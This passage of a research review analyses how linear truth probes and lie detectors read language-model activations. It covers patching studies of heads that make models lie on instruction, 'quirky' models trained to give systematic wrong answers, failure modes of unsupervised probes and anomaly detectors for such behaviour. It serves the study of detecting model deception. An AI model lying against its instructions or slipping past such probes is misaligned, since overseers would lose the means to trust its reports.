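Ravfogel and colleagues also trained a less restricted one-layer model, which learned its embeddings and attention pattern. It had 512 subjects and 512 attributes, and 99% of its training sequences were true. Within the first 1,000 batches of 128 sequences, the model memorised the facts and gave the correct second attribute a probability near 1, even in false sequences. A linear probe began to separate true sequences from false ones only after about 7,500 batches. Around the same time, the model began to give the correct attribute a lower probability after a false first pair.

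The trained model used a mechanism similar to the simple model's. Along the main axis of variation, a subject's embedding was roughly the negative of its correct attribute's, so averaging a true pair gave a vector near zero. Before normalisation, probes did no better than guessing the majority class, but true and false pairs became separable immediately after it.

The encoding took longer to emerge when false sequences were rarer, but it still appeared when only one in a thousand was false. It did not appear when every sequence was true. The simple model with equal attention still learns to separate true from false sequences in that case, but a model that can learn where to attend soon focuses on the current subject and ignores the first pair.

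Adding layers changes where the signal originates. In four of five three-layer runs, the model compared the first pair at y, and the second layer copied the result to x′, where the model predicts the second attribute. Direct attribution for a probe at x′ would therefore identify the copying head but not the earlier comparison at y.

### From the toy to pretrained models

To move closer to natural language, Ravfogel and colleagues trained small transformers with MLPs on sentences from CounterFact, a collection of simple facts. They paired true sentences with true ones and false with false, using one type of fact at a time, such as where someone worked. The models again memorised the facts first and separated true from false later.

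They also tested whether false context affects a pretrained model as the hypothesis predicts. Llama-3-8B assigned about 4.6 times less probability to the correct answer in a sentence about the language someone speaks when the two preceding sentences were false than when they were true. Adding three times the difference between the average true and false activations at layer 11 tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false context. These results fit the hypothesis, but a model that simply continued a pattern of errors would also be less likely to answer correctly after false sentences.

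The training history of Pythia-6.9B, an older open model, was less clear-cut. Ravfogel and colleagues measured how often it completed facts correctly and how well a probe could tell whether the preceding statements were true or false:

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 |
| 80,000 | 82% | 0.80 |
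| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 |

Memorisation rose fastest early in training, but the truth signal improved while the model was still learning facts, so the two phases overlapped. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that this is because new facts keep appearing throughout a large model's training.

They found no evidence that normalisation creates the separation in Pythia, where the signal built up gradually over many layers. The toy model also normalises the residual stream itself, whereas Llama normalises only the copies that its components read. In Llama, a later component would therefore have to write a signal created by normalisation back into the residual stream before a probe on the raw stream could detect it. Fitting one probe to Llama's raw activations and another to the normalised copy at the same layer can show whether the toy model's problem arises in Llama. If only the second probe separates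 true from false, the trace has to let the normalisation scale vary.

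## Do the components that activate the probe also drive what the model says?

Suppose a user tells a model to lie and then asks whether Tokyo is in Japan. Some components have to recall where Tokyo is, others to apply the instruction, and others to produce the word "False". To catch the lie, a probe's score must depend on the recall but not on the later steps.

If the probe and the answer depend on the same components, whatever turns the answer from "True" to "False" will probably change the probe's score too, and the probe will miss the lie. If they depend on entirely separate components, the score can stay high while the model lies, but the probe may be reading information that the model never uses to answer. A lie detector works best when the probe and the answer share the components that recall the fact but not those that apply the instruction to lie.

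### Effects on the probe and effects on the answer

Most patching studies measure the effect on the model's output. For true-or-false questions, this can be the margin

M = logit("True") − logit("False"),

and the answer changes when M changes sign. The same patch can affect M and the probe score w·x very differently. A component above the layer that the probe reads can change M but not the score. A component below it can change the score along a direction that later layers ignore.

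The choice of prompts matters just as much. Take an ideal truth probe and a model that always lies when told to:

| Statement | Instruction | Probe score | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Be honest | 4 | 3 |
| True | Lie | 4 | −3 |
| False | Be honest | 0 | −3 |
| False | Lie | 0 | 3 |

Patching from the honest run into the lying run of the same true statement can move M from −3 to 3, but the probe score is 4 in both runs, so components have no score difference to restore. This kind of patching identifies components that carry the instruction or its result. Patching between a true statement and a false one under the same instruction can change both M and the probe score. A head can therefore be crucial to lying and still contribute nothing to a truth probe's score difference.

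### Confidence and accuracy depend on similar layers

Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the broadest evidence for shared components in *SCIURus*, which studies a probe for confidence rather than truth. The probe estimates the "probability that I know", the chance that the model will answer a question correctly. They ran the model 32 times on each question and trained a logistic probe to predict the share of correct answers from the activation after the last layer, at the end of the question. They used eight Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 13 billion parameters and five datasets, mostly of factual questions.

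Their first experiment was a form of activation patching called causal tracing. They replaced the embeddings of the question's subject with zeros, then restored one activation at a time from the ordinary run. They recorded the probability m of the first token of the correct answer, and the probe's output p. If the same parts of the model matter to both, restoring an activation should recover the same share of each:

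[m(restored) − m(corrupted)] / [m(clean) − m(corrupted)] = [p(restored) − p(corrupted)] / [p(clean) − p(corrupted)].

For example, suppose that removing the subject lowers m from 0.9 to 0.1 and p from 0.8 to 0.2. An activation that brings p halfway back, to 0.5, should also bring m back to 0.5.

In most cases, this rule explained more than 60% of the variance in m. It did better than chance for 403 of 414 combinations of model and question. The most important activations were in early layers at the subject's tokens and in later layers at the end of the question.

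Ablation gave a weaker match. Teplica and colleagues zeroed one attention or MLP layer at a time and used the change in the probe's average output to predict the fall in accuracy. They report that this explained a median of 33% of the variance over 38 combinations of model and dataset, although the individual results in their appendix have a median of about 51%. The prediction beat chance in 36 of the 38, but R² was negative in six, meaning that guessing the average accuracy every time would have been better. The lowest values were about −0.8, for two versions of Llama-2-13B.

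They also removed random sets of layers and used regression to estimate each layer's effect on accuracy and on the probe. The two sets of estimates correlated better than chance in every case except one, but R² was only 0.06 to 0.53. A layer's effect on the probe therefore predicts its effect on the answer moderately well at best.

In the causal tracing too, interventions generally affected the probe more than the answer. The attention heads that moved the confidence signal to the end of the question were often in different layers from those that moved the answer there. When the question contained the answer, as in one about who owns Google Street View, restoring "Google" raised the model's confidence but lowered the probability of the correct answer. Teplica and colleagues also left out questions for which the correct answer had a probability of 5% or less, because there was almost nothing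 to restore. These include questions that the model answers confidently but wrongly. They suggest that the probe may follow the path to the wrong answer in these cases. A lie detector would have to work in such cases, because the output is false.

The design also makes some overlap inevitable. The probe reads the activation after the last layer, which the unembedding matrix turns into the next token, so anything that affects that token must also change the probe's input. The probe's training labels depend on the model's answers as well.

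General damage could explain part of the ablation result, since Teplica and colleagues note that zeroing an early or late MLP sometimes stops the model from producing coherent text. The results for Llama-2-13B on a set of school science questions make this explanation more plausible. The probe had a balanced accuracy of 50.1%, no better than guessing, yet the ablation prediction had its second-best fit of the 38 on that set (R² = 0.84). The probe may still have ranked the questions sensibly, because a probe that returns more than 0.5 for every question also has a balanced accuracy of 50%.

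### Splitting a truth probe into sparse features

*Decodability is Not Causality* argues that what activates the probe is separate from what drives the model's answer, using a truth probe rather than a confidence probe. The researchers told Gemma-2-9B to lie about simple factual statements and read its residual stream at layer 20, just before the answer. Their probe distinguished true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

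They then split the probe direction w with a sparse autoencoder of 16,384 features and ranked the features by the size of w·dᵢ, where dᵢ is a feature's decoder vector, ignoring how active each feature was. They also ranked the features using the gradient of M with respect to each feature's activation, which estimates how sensitive the answer is to that feature. The top 100 features of the two rankings had 12 in common, a small overlap but about 20 times what chance would give.

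To test the rankings, the researchers subtracted sets of features from the activation and counted how many answers changed. Removing 16 features that ranked highly for both the probe and the answer changed 13% of answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The probe-only features shifted the probe's score about five times as much as the shared ones did. The gap in changed answers was smaller on statements not used for the rankings, where removing shared features changed 12.2% of answers and removing probe-only features changed 8.5%.

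A further comparison suggests that the ranking method causes much of this separation. All of these sets contain 16 features, apart from the whole direction:

| What the researchers removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| Features chosen to reproduce the probe score | 17.6% |
| Features high in both rankings | 12.1% |
| Features with the largest w·dᵢ | 6.1% |
| Random features | 0.8% |

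For the second row, the researchers trained a sparse mask to reproduce the probe's score from a few features, a method that takes activations into account. Only 3 of the 16 features it selected were also among the 16 with the largest w·dᵢ. The features that produced the score changed nearly as many answers as removing the entire direction did. Direct attribution also multiplies w·dᵢ by the activation, so it would probably select similar features. The paper gives good reason not to rank features by a probe's weights alone, but its results suggest more overlap between the features that activate the probe and those that drive the model's answers than its title does.

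The choice of probe matters here too. The researchers avoided logistic regression because its most heavily weighted features depended on the penalty. The top 30 features of the unpenalised probe and the most strongly penalised one had an overlap of only 0.07, where 1 would mean identical lists, although training accuracy never fell below 98%. The features that a logistic probe shares with the output may therefore also depend on the penalty.

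It is also unclear what the shared features represent. Removing 16 of them changed 86 of 800 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. This is partly because the model had answered "True" 710 times, but it also changed a larger share of its "True" answers (12%) than of its "False" ones (4%). Removing the features did not make the model more honest, since accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%. This drop implies that about 74 of the 90 changes replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

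The paper's explanation is that the features carry evidence that a statement is true, so removing them takes away support for answering "True". This makes sense for an honest model, but for a model that uses the truth to lie, evidence that a statement is true should favour "False". The features may instead push the model towards answering "True", whatever the facts. Gemma was not a consistent liar in this experiment, since it called 89% of the statements true and was right about 40% of them. The study also covers only one model, one layer and one autoencoder.

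### Removing a probe direction from Minerva-7B

Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, tested a probe on falsehoods that come from the user. They gave Minerva-7B, a model trained mainly on Italian and English text, prompts with a false premise, such as a question about the population of "London, capital of France". They worded each of 25 facts in five ways, and the model answered 29 of the 125 prompts incorrectly. They then converted the activations of layers 19 to 29 into scores for words. For 25 of the 29 incorrect answers, the correct word ("Paris" in the example above) was still among the ten highest-scoring words.

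They removed various directions from these layers on the 25 prompts and let the model answer again:

| Direction removed | Answers changed | Answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| The false word ("London") | 22 of 25 | 11 |
| The correct word ("Paris") | 12 of 25 | 0 |
| A random direction | 7 of 25 | 0 |
| The probe direction | 3 of 25 | 0 |

The probe had learned from 640 prompts about other facts to distinguish false premises from true ones, with an accuracy of 0.77 at layer 10. Davide and Collovà conclude that a model doesn't necessarily use the information that a linear probe can decode. That is true in general, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. Even if removing the probe direction corrected 11% of such answers, a sample of 25 would show no corrections about one time in twenty. Eighteen of the 25 prompts also present the falsehood in the same way. The probe's accuracy was only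 about 0.61 in the layers where Davide and Collovà removed its direction.

A more serious problem is that the test measures the wrong effect. If the model uses this direction to detect false premises, removing it should make the model accept more of them. But Davide and Collovà removed it only on prompts where the model had already failed to correct the falsehood. The 96 prompts that the model answered correctly would be a better test. Removing the direction for "London" had a large effect, but partly because doing so makes that word harder for the model to produce.

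### Attention heads that make a model lie

*Localizing Lying in Llama* (2023) started from the model's output instead of a probe. The researchers told LLaMA-2-70B-chat either to be honest or to lie about easy true-or-false statements, then patched attention outputs from the honest run into the lying run. Patching layers 19 to 23 raised accuracy from 2% to 63%. They then left one head at a time out of the patch and found 46 heads, 0.9% of the model's total, whose omission lowered accuracy. Patching only these 46 raised accuracy to 83%, perhaps because some of the other heads had worked against the change. The reverse patch, from the lying run into the honest one, lowered accuracy from 96% to 20%.

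The researchers chose the heads using 50 statements and one pair of prompts, but the patch also worked with many other topics and prompts. Its effect was weaker on statements about inventions and chemical elements, where accuracy often stayed below 50%.

Both runs contain the same statement, so the 46 heads may carry the instruction, the truth of the statement or a combination of the two. The researchers left this open. They also trained a separate probe on each head. In the early and middle layers, a fair number of probes trained on honest prompts also worked on lying prompts, with accuracies of up to 90%. After about layer 23, the accuracy of many fell as low as 10%, and the probes trained under the two instructions pointed in nearly opposite directions.

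One explanation is that the model first estimates whether the statement is true and then reverses the result around layers 19 to 23. The components that recall the fact could then drive both the model's answer and a probe below those layers, but the heads that reverse the result would affect only the answer. A probe above those layers would read the answer. Mallen and colleagues found a similar change with depth in their quirky models, where some later probes tracked Bob's wrong answers.

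Direct logit attribution alone would have missed the 46 heads. Attention layers below layer 40 added almost nothing directly to the logit difference between the two answers, so these heads must act through later components.

*Can LLMs Lie?* (Huan, Prabhudesai et al., 2025) found an even smaller set of heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Zeroing 12 of the model's 1,024 heads made it give false answers, when told to lie, only about as often as it does by mistake. The paper traces much of the lying process to the formatting tokens between the user's question and the model's reply. In layers 10 to 12, attention brings these tokens the subject of the question and the instruction to lie, and around layer 13 the last token reads the result. Zeroing the MLPs at these tokens in roughly the first 15 layers often made the model tell the truth.

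Similar interventions did not show this pattern when the model answered honestly. This suggests that lying adds steps to the recall of a fact but leaves the recall itself intact, as a lie detector would need it to be. But Huan and colleagues measured only the model's answers, as did the patching experiments on LLaMA-2-70B, so neither study shows how the lying heads affect a truth probe's score.

### Heads that carry a correctness direction to the output

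*COMPASS* suggests that only a few of the heads that carry decodable information are useful for changing the answer. The confidence probe of Teplica and colleagues predicts whether the model will answer a problem correctly, and the correctness directions that Dutta and colleagues steered along capture something close to this.

The controls show how much the choice of heads matters. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Dutta and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B in several ways:

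| Heads steered | Direction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 40.8% |
| Eight chosen by effect on output tokens | Correctness | 45.0% |
| Eight random heads from the same layers | Correctness | 41.1% |
| Eight chosen by effect on output tokens | Random | 39.7% |

The difference between the chosen heads and the random ones was only about 20 problems. The effect was clearer on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, where steering along the correctness direction raised accuracy from 65.0% to 82.9% and reversing the direction lowered it to 46.8%.

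This doesn't show that the chosen heads normally determine whether the answer is right. In one comparison, Dutta and colleagues shifted the heads in Llama by almost 16 standard deviations, far beyond their usual range. Part of the gain also came from the switch to worked solutions. The score they used to choose heads measures how directly a head promotes certain output tokens, so it was close to zero in the first two thirds of the model. Heads like the 46 in LLaMA-2-70B, which affect the answer through later layers, could easily get a low score.

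### Reconciling the results

Some of the disagreement comes from the size of the components tested. In *SCIURus*, Teplica and colleagues suggest that a component contributes to the model's confidence only if it can also contribute information about the answer, but they tested whole layers. If one head in a layer carries a confidence signal and another drives the answer, zeroing the layer affects both, so the two functions appear to share a component. Testing each head separately would show that they use different ones. The layer-level overlap in *SCIURus* is therefore compatible with the finding in *COMPASS* that few of the heads that carry decodable information are good places to steer.

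The task and the depth of the probe matter too. When a model answers factual questions honestly, its confidence and accuracy should usually rise and fall together. An instruction to lie can separate the truth from the answer, but perhaps only after the middle layers, so a late probe is more likely than an early one to share components with the answer. Palit and colleagues' ablations showed the opposite pattern, separating the probe from the output less cleanly for truthfulness at layer 14 than for toxicity at layer 22. Depth may have contributed to this difference, but it can't be the only factor.

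Zeroing a layer deletes everything it writes, including information unrelated to the probe, so it can exaggerate how much the probe and the model's output depend on the same components. Removing a single direction can hide that overlap, because later layers may recover the same information from the thousands of directions that remain.

It is still unclear how much a truth direction controls a model's answers. Removing one changed 18% of Gemma's answers and 3 of Minerva's 25. In earlier experiments, adding one moved LLaMA-2-13B most of the way towards the answers it gave for true statements, while adding one to Jayabahu's deceptive Gemma model had almost no effect. The experiments differ in model, layer, task and the size of the change, so we can't tell which of these explains the different results.

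We also don't know whether a truth probe and a lie depend on the same components to recall the fact. The lying studies suggest that they do, but those studies did not trace a probe. *Decodability is Not Causality* measured both the probe and the answer, but the shared features it found pushed the answer towards "True" in a model that was supposed to lie. To resolve this, researchers could patch the same heads and MLPs in one model, using true and false statements under honest and lying instructions, and record both the probe score and M. A component that recalls the fact should affect the probe score in the same way under both instructions, but push M in opposite directions.

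## What might a truth probe be reading instead of belief, and how would a trace tell?

A probe can separate true statements from false ones by reading any property that differs between them in its training data. That property may be the model's belief, which here means only that the model represents the statement as true, or it may be something that usually accompanies truth. The table lists six properties of the second kind. For each, it gives the components that a trace should find if the probe reads that property, and a pair of prompts that should produce different results depending on whether the probe reads that property or belief.

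| What the probe may read | What a trace should find | Prompts that separate it from belief |
|---|---|---|
| Topic or style | Features for a subject or kind of text, contributing equally to both prompts | "The city of Tokyo is in Japan." and "The city of Tokyo is in Peru." Only belief predicts different scores. |
| How likely the text is | Components that predict the last word before it appears, or compare it with that prediction | "Paris is not in Australia." and "Paris is not in France." Belief favours the former, but likelihood often favours the latter. |
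| What a speaker in the text thinks | Heads that attend to the speaker's verdict | The same well-known fact after "Alice thinks this is true" and "Alice thinks this is false". Belief predicts equal scores. |
| What people commonly say | MLPs that recall a familiar claim from its subject | "Bats can see." and "Bats are blind." Belief favours the former, common opinion the latter. |
| Whether the model recognises the entity | Features at the end of a name that are active whatever the text says about it | "The city of Mâcon is in France." and "The city of Tokyo is in Peru." Belief favours the former, recognition the latter. |
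| The answer the model is about to give | Heads that attend to an instruction or a character's name, and late components that promote "True" | The same statement with instructions to be honest and to lie. Belief predicts equal scores. |

These pairs work only if the model has learned the facts, which researchers can check by testing it with a neutral prompt. They also test only the alternative explanations that somebody has thought of. A trace can reveal an unexpected one, but it can be ambiguous by itself. For example, the MLPs that retrieve "bats are blind" as a common saying may also retrieve facts, and the place-name features in Palit and colleagues' truthfulness graphs could be part of either a topic detector or a comparison of city and country.

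Earlier sections gave evidence for two alternatives to belief. Likelihood closely tracked truth in Marks and Tegmark's affirmative statements, but the relationship reversed in the negated ones, and some late-layer probes followed the model's answer. The best evidence that a probe can follow a speaker's view comes from research on contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe without labels on "Yes" and "No" versions of a question.

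### Any property can satisfy the CCS loss

Burns and colleagues based CCS on the idea that few features in a language model besides truth are consistent under negation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss does not single out truth at all. Take any yes-or-no property h of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, and let h be 1 or 0. A probe that returns p⁺ = h for the "Yes" version and p⁻ = 1 − h for the "No" version has the loss

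L = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0 + 0.

The probe scores the question by averaging p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which gives h. Any way of sorting the questions into two groups can therefore achieve a perfect loss.

Another of their theorems starts from a trained probe. For any question, we can replace p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻. This reverses the verdict but leaves the loss unchanged if the confidence term treats 0 and 1 symmetrically, as in their corrected version. We can therefore get any set of verdicts at the same loss by choosing which questions to reverse.

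The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can represent them or that training will find them. Whether CCS finds truth therefore depends on which features are prominent in the activations, which has to be determined by experiment.

### Random words and Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on film reviews, mainly with Chinchilla, at layer 30 of 80. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the other half. The probe should have learned whether a review was positive or negative, but its accuracy fell to chance, 50%. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. Principal component analysis and k-means clustering, two standard methods that ignore negation, mostly did the same.

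No ordinary dataset contains such an odd pattern, so they also tried a more realistic prompt. It described Alice as an expert on film reviews whom everyone copies, then gave her opinion, chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the review's sentiment poorly. A T5 model trained to follow instructions showed an equally clear effect only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times. These results are harder to interpret, because a reader who believed the prompt would treat Alice's opinion as good evidence about the review.

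In a third version, Alice's opinion was only implied. The task was to name the topic of a text, and the examples in the prompt showed Alice answering correctly except when the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes predicted Alice's wrong answer, though they did well on other topics. The other unsupervised methods were much less affected.

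Farquhar and colleagues point out that in the explicit version, these probes may detect only whether two words match, which is a simpler explanation than that they read what Alice believes. The prompt contains Alice's verdict, "positive" or "negative", and ends with one of the same two words as the proposed answer.

The arithmetic of CCS supports part of this explanation. If a probe's output depended only on Alice's verdict, it would be the same for both versions of a question. The average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ would then always be 0.5, and the probe could not classify anything. To predict Alice's opinion, the probe has to return a high number when her verdict matches the proposed answer and a low one when it doesn't. A linear probe can't compute that match from the two words separately, for the same reason that no linear separator could detect matching pairs in the toy model of Ravfogel and colleagues,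 so the activations must already contain a combination of the two words.

A trace could distinguish the two explanations. If the probe detects matching words, tracing its score should lead back to heads that attend from the proposed answer to an earlier copy of the same word, and those heads should respond the same way when the earlier word has nothing to do with Alice. If the probe detects Alice's opinion, the same components should contribute when the prompt expresses that opinion in other words, such as "Alice loved it". The "Banana" result is stranger, because a model has no obvious reason to combine an irrelevant word with the answer before it. A trace would show where the model combines them, but Farquhar and colleagues did not trace any of their probes.

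They also varied the instructions for TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions. For Chinchilla, the unsupervised probes were inaccurate with a plain prompt but improved when the prompt asked for literal answers free of common myths, whether or not it attributed those answers to a professor. A probe that reads what people commonly say could behave like this, because the instruction changes whose view is relevant. But the differences between prompts were less systematic in the other models, and the experiment did not test whether the inaccurate probes were following misconceptions or performing poorly for some other reason.

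### How many belief-like features are there?

Farquhar and colleagues attribute to Burns one reply to these results, that a model may have only a few features that behave like beliefs, so researchers can list them and work out which one is the model's own. They disagree, because a model that predicts internet text would benefit from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. All of those beliefs could satisfy negation consistency, and probably any stricter consistency property. Their argument is plausible, but nobody has counted such features, and the experiments found at most one rival at a time. Logistic regression with labels worked well in every experiment, so the results are mainly evidence against searching for truth without labels.

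Prominence matters so much because the confidence term pulls the probe towards directions of high variation. Schouten and Bloem measured this on film reviews. A probe trained with the confidence term alone had an average cosine similarity of over 0.5 with the direction of greatest variation, while one trained with the consistency term alone put almost no weight on the directions with the most variation. Along a direction with hardly any variation, all scores are near zero and so look consistent. For example, 0.02 and 0.03 add up to only 0.05, while 3.0 and −2.9 add up to 0.1, even though only the second pair has opposite signs.

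Schouten and Bloem therefore ask for relative consistency, where the sum of the two scores should be small compared with their magnitudes. This turns the search into an eigenvalue problem with an exact solution, so the result no longer depends on a random start. Their method matched the accuracy of CCS on many of their datasets. The eigenvalues also indicate whether a dataset isolates a single contrasting feature, and the datasets on which CCS was unreliable did not isolate one.

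Relative consistency makes the search more stable, but it doesn't make the result more likely to be a belief. A probe is also perfectly consistent in this sense if it returns 3 when Alice's verdict matches the proposed answer and −3 when it doesn't. Schouten and Bloem acknowledge that they would expect this consistency from any binary variable.

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) controlled for superficial cues in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*. They applied CCS to pairs of harmful and safe statements in 16 models, where the safe statement often differed only by the word "not". They then replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In models that had separated the original pairs well, the scores got worse, as expected if the probe depended on the negation rather than just on an extra token. But the statements concern stereotypes about groups,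 so a probe could pass this test by reading social approval. The same replacement would be a useful control when tracing a truth probe, because components that respond to "ttt" as they do to "not" can't be computing negation.

### Statements that are neither true nor false

Most truth probes have no way to indicate that the model has no opinion about a statement. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested how probes handle such statements in 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. They wrote true and false statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, plus statements that a model can't have learned are true or false because they describe invented entities, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate."

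Researchers gave three existing kinds of probe a way to abstain. Conformal prediction turned each score into a set of plausible labels, and a statement counted as "neither" unless the set contained exactly one label. The probes still often classified invented statements confidently as true or false. A high score therefore doesn't always mean the model represents the statement as true, even if the probe is accurate on facts the model knows.

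Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad then trained separate linear probes to detect "true", "false" and "neither", and combined them. The combined probe did better, including on topics it had not been trained on. The directions for "true" and "false" were not opposites. By one measure, they spanned 1.93 dimensions, where a single axis would give 1 and the maximum is 2. They conclude that models do not encode truth and falsehood symmetrically, and that "neither" is a distinct signal.

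There is another way to explain both findings. Every "neither" statement contains invented names, so its signal may only indicate that the model doesn't recognise them. Suppose that the activations have one axis for truth and another for unfamiliar names, with true statements at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and invented ones at (0, 3). To find the direction for "true", subtract the average of the other two classes:

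(1, 0) − (−0.5, 1.5) = (1.5, −1.5).

The same calculation gives (−1.5, −1.5) for "false". The two directions are perpendicular rather than opposite, even though truth lies on a single axis in this example, because each probe also has to reject unfamiliar names.

The training procedure is another possible reason for overlap. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad train both probes to reject the words before the end of a statement, such as "The city of Riga is in", so both may include a direction for the point at which a statement becomes complete. They acknowledge that their invented statements need further validation. One test would use familiar names in statements whose truth nobody knows yet, such as a claim about the weather in Tokyo in ten years. If the "neither" signal is absence of belief, it should also appear for these statements, and a trace should not lead mainly to features at the names.

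### Entity recognition

Name recognition is the easiest alternative explanation to look for, because researchers have partly traced how models do it. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma-2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. They then searched sparse autoencoders for features that were active at the last token of known names but rarely at that of unknown names, or the reverse.

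Some features separated known from unknown names across all four types of entity. In Gemma-2-2B, a "known" feature was active on "Michael Jordan", and an "unknown" feature was active on the misspelt "Michael Joordan". The features that separated the names best appeared from about layer 9 onwards. On 283 titles of songs released after the models' training data ended, the "unknown" features were more active and the "known" features less so, as expected.

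These features affect whether the model answers a question. Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of Gemma-2-2B 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the "unknown" direction made the model decline almost every time, and preventing any component from writing that direction made it decline much less often. Adding the "known" direction to a question about an invented player made the model state a date of birth for him. The added vectors were large, about twice the usual length of the residual stream. The effects were weaker in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

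Early heads probably combine the parts of a name at its last token, as they did during factual recall in Pythia-2.8B. Later heads, notably head 5 in layer 18 and head 3 in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, attend from the end of the prompt to that token and retrieve facts about the entity, and they attend more strongly when the name is known. Adding the "unknown" direction at the name reduced this attention even for a known entity, while adding the "known" direction increased it. A random vector of the same length served as a comparison. Recognizing a name therefore seems to control how much information the later heads retrieve.

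A truth probe could pick up recognition in two ways. Attention heads might copy the recognition features to the position the probe reads, in which case direct attribution, followed by tracing one step further back, would find them. Or the features might affect the probe's score only by changing how strongly the retrieval heads attend to the name. An attribution graph with frozen attention would miss this second route, but query-key attribution could reveal it.

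A probe that reads belief could still have recognition features in its trace, because a model probably has to recognise Tokyo before it can recall where Tokyo is. The test is whether those features account for the difference in the probe's scores for "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" and "The city of Tokyo is in Peru". Both sentences name Tokyo and a familiar country, so a probe that reads only recognition should give them similar scores.

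### What the Bob models predict for a trace

The rival explanations are easier to separate in a model whose errors follow a known rule, such as the quirky models that answer correctly for Alice and wrongly for Bob. Mallen and colleagues trained 96 of them, one for each combination of eight base models and 12 tasks. Bob's errors come from plausible shortcuts, such as taking the largest city in a region to be its capital, or deciding that two sentences contradict each other if one contains a word like "not".

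When researchers trained probes only on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones, the best method recovered 75% of the gap between untruthful and truthful contexts. Mallen and colleagues use "context-independent knowledge" to mean a representation of the right answer that persists, mainly in the middle layers, when the model outputs something else. In the last layer, a new probe trained with correct labels could still recover the right answer from Bob's prompts almost as well as from Alice's (AUROCs of 0.862 and 0.867). So when a late-layer probe trained on Alice's prompts follows Bob's errors, it does so because of the probe's direction, not because the layer has lost the information.

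A trace could test this using a sum such as 23 + 41, shown to the model with the right answer, 64, and with the answer that Bob accepts, 74, each under Alice's name and under Bob's. If a middle-layer probe reads context-independent knowledge, the components behind its score should favour 64 by a similar amount under both names, and patching the name from "Alice" to "Bob" should change the model's answer but hardly affect the score. If the probe reads the upcoming answer, the patch should make 74 score higher than 64, and the trace should lead to heads that attend to the name. The test needs to compare the two answers as well as the two names, because a component that responds only to the topic of arithmetic would also contribute equally under both names.

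Mallen and colleagues did not perform this trace, and the prediction may be easier to fulfil in their models than in models that really lie. They started from models that already had much of the relevant knowledge and usually changed them only slightly, so training may have added Bob's errors on top of an intact computation. Full fine-tuning, which can change all the weights, gave similar results, recovering 53% of the gap on average, compared with 56% for the smaller changes. Neither method shows what happens in a model that learned to mislead over a long period of training.

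The unsupervised methods also behaved as Farquhar and colleagues' results suggest. CCS recovered 54% of the gap on Bob's hard questions when trained on Alice's easy ones, but 15% when trained on all the questions, including Bob's. In Mistral 7B, mixing prompt wordings cut the share recovered from 67% to about zero, and ending every prompt with the same question about factual correctness brought it back up to 52%. Differences in speaker and wording may have given CCS other prominent features to find.

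### Is the score high for its usual reason?

A probe can read belief on most inputs and something else on a few. For example, its score on trusted statements might come mainly from components that recall facts, while the same score on a new statement might come from a head that attends to "Alice thinks this is true". Tracing the score back to the components that produced it would reveal this change, which the score alone would not show.

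Paul Christiano described a general version of this idea in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), the Alignment Research Center's follow-up to its report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). His example is a model that predicts what cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. It may predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will stay there, or because somebody will tamper with the cameras. Christiano proposes finding an explanation for the model's predictions on cases without tampering, then testing whether that explanation still holds for a new case. People would not need to understand the explanation.

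Mallen and colleagues tried a simple detector of this kind. For each question, they collected the outputs of the probes at all layers into one vector s. They calculated the mean μ and covariance Σ of these vectors on Alice's easy questions, and measured how unusual a new question was by

distance = √[(s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)].

This distance takes account of which outputs normally go together. Suppose a middle probe and a late probe each have a mean output of 0 and a standard deviation of 3, and their outputs have a correlation of 0.9. Outputs of 3 and 3 are at a distance of about 1. Outputs of 3 and −3 are at a distance of about 4.5, although each is ordinary by itself. A model that represents a statement as true but is about to label it false could produce this second pair.

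The detector distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of about 0.94. It was nearly perfect on most tasks and weaker on three where the models had not learned Bob's errors well. This suggests it responded largely to the change in answers. It stayed above chance on those three tasks, however, so the name or some other difference probably helped. A third character who answers correctly would be a good control. The detector used only probe outputs, so it could show that their pattern was unusual but not which components caused it.

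EleutherAI, the research group behind the Bob models, built detectors from attribution patching. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none of them consistently did better than detectors that used only activations, even though attributions seem better suited to the task because they describe how the model arrived at a result. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* compares many kinds of detector on such models and reports good results on some tasks, but no detector that works across all models and tasks.

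For a fixed model and probe, the attributions are calculated from the activations, so they contain no information that the activations lack. They can make a change easier to find, but errors in the gradient estimate may make it harder. Their advantage is that they identify the components responsible for an unusual score, which detection accuracy doesn't measure.

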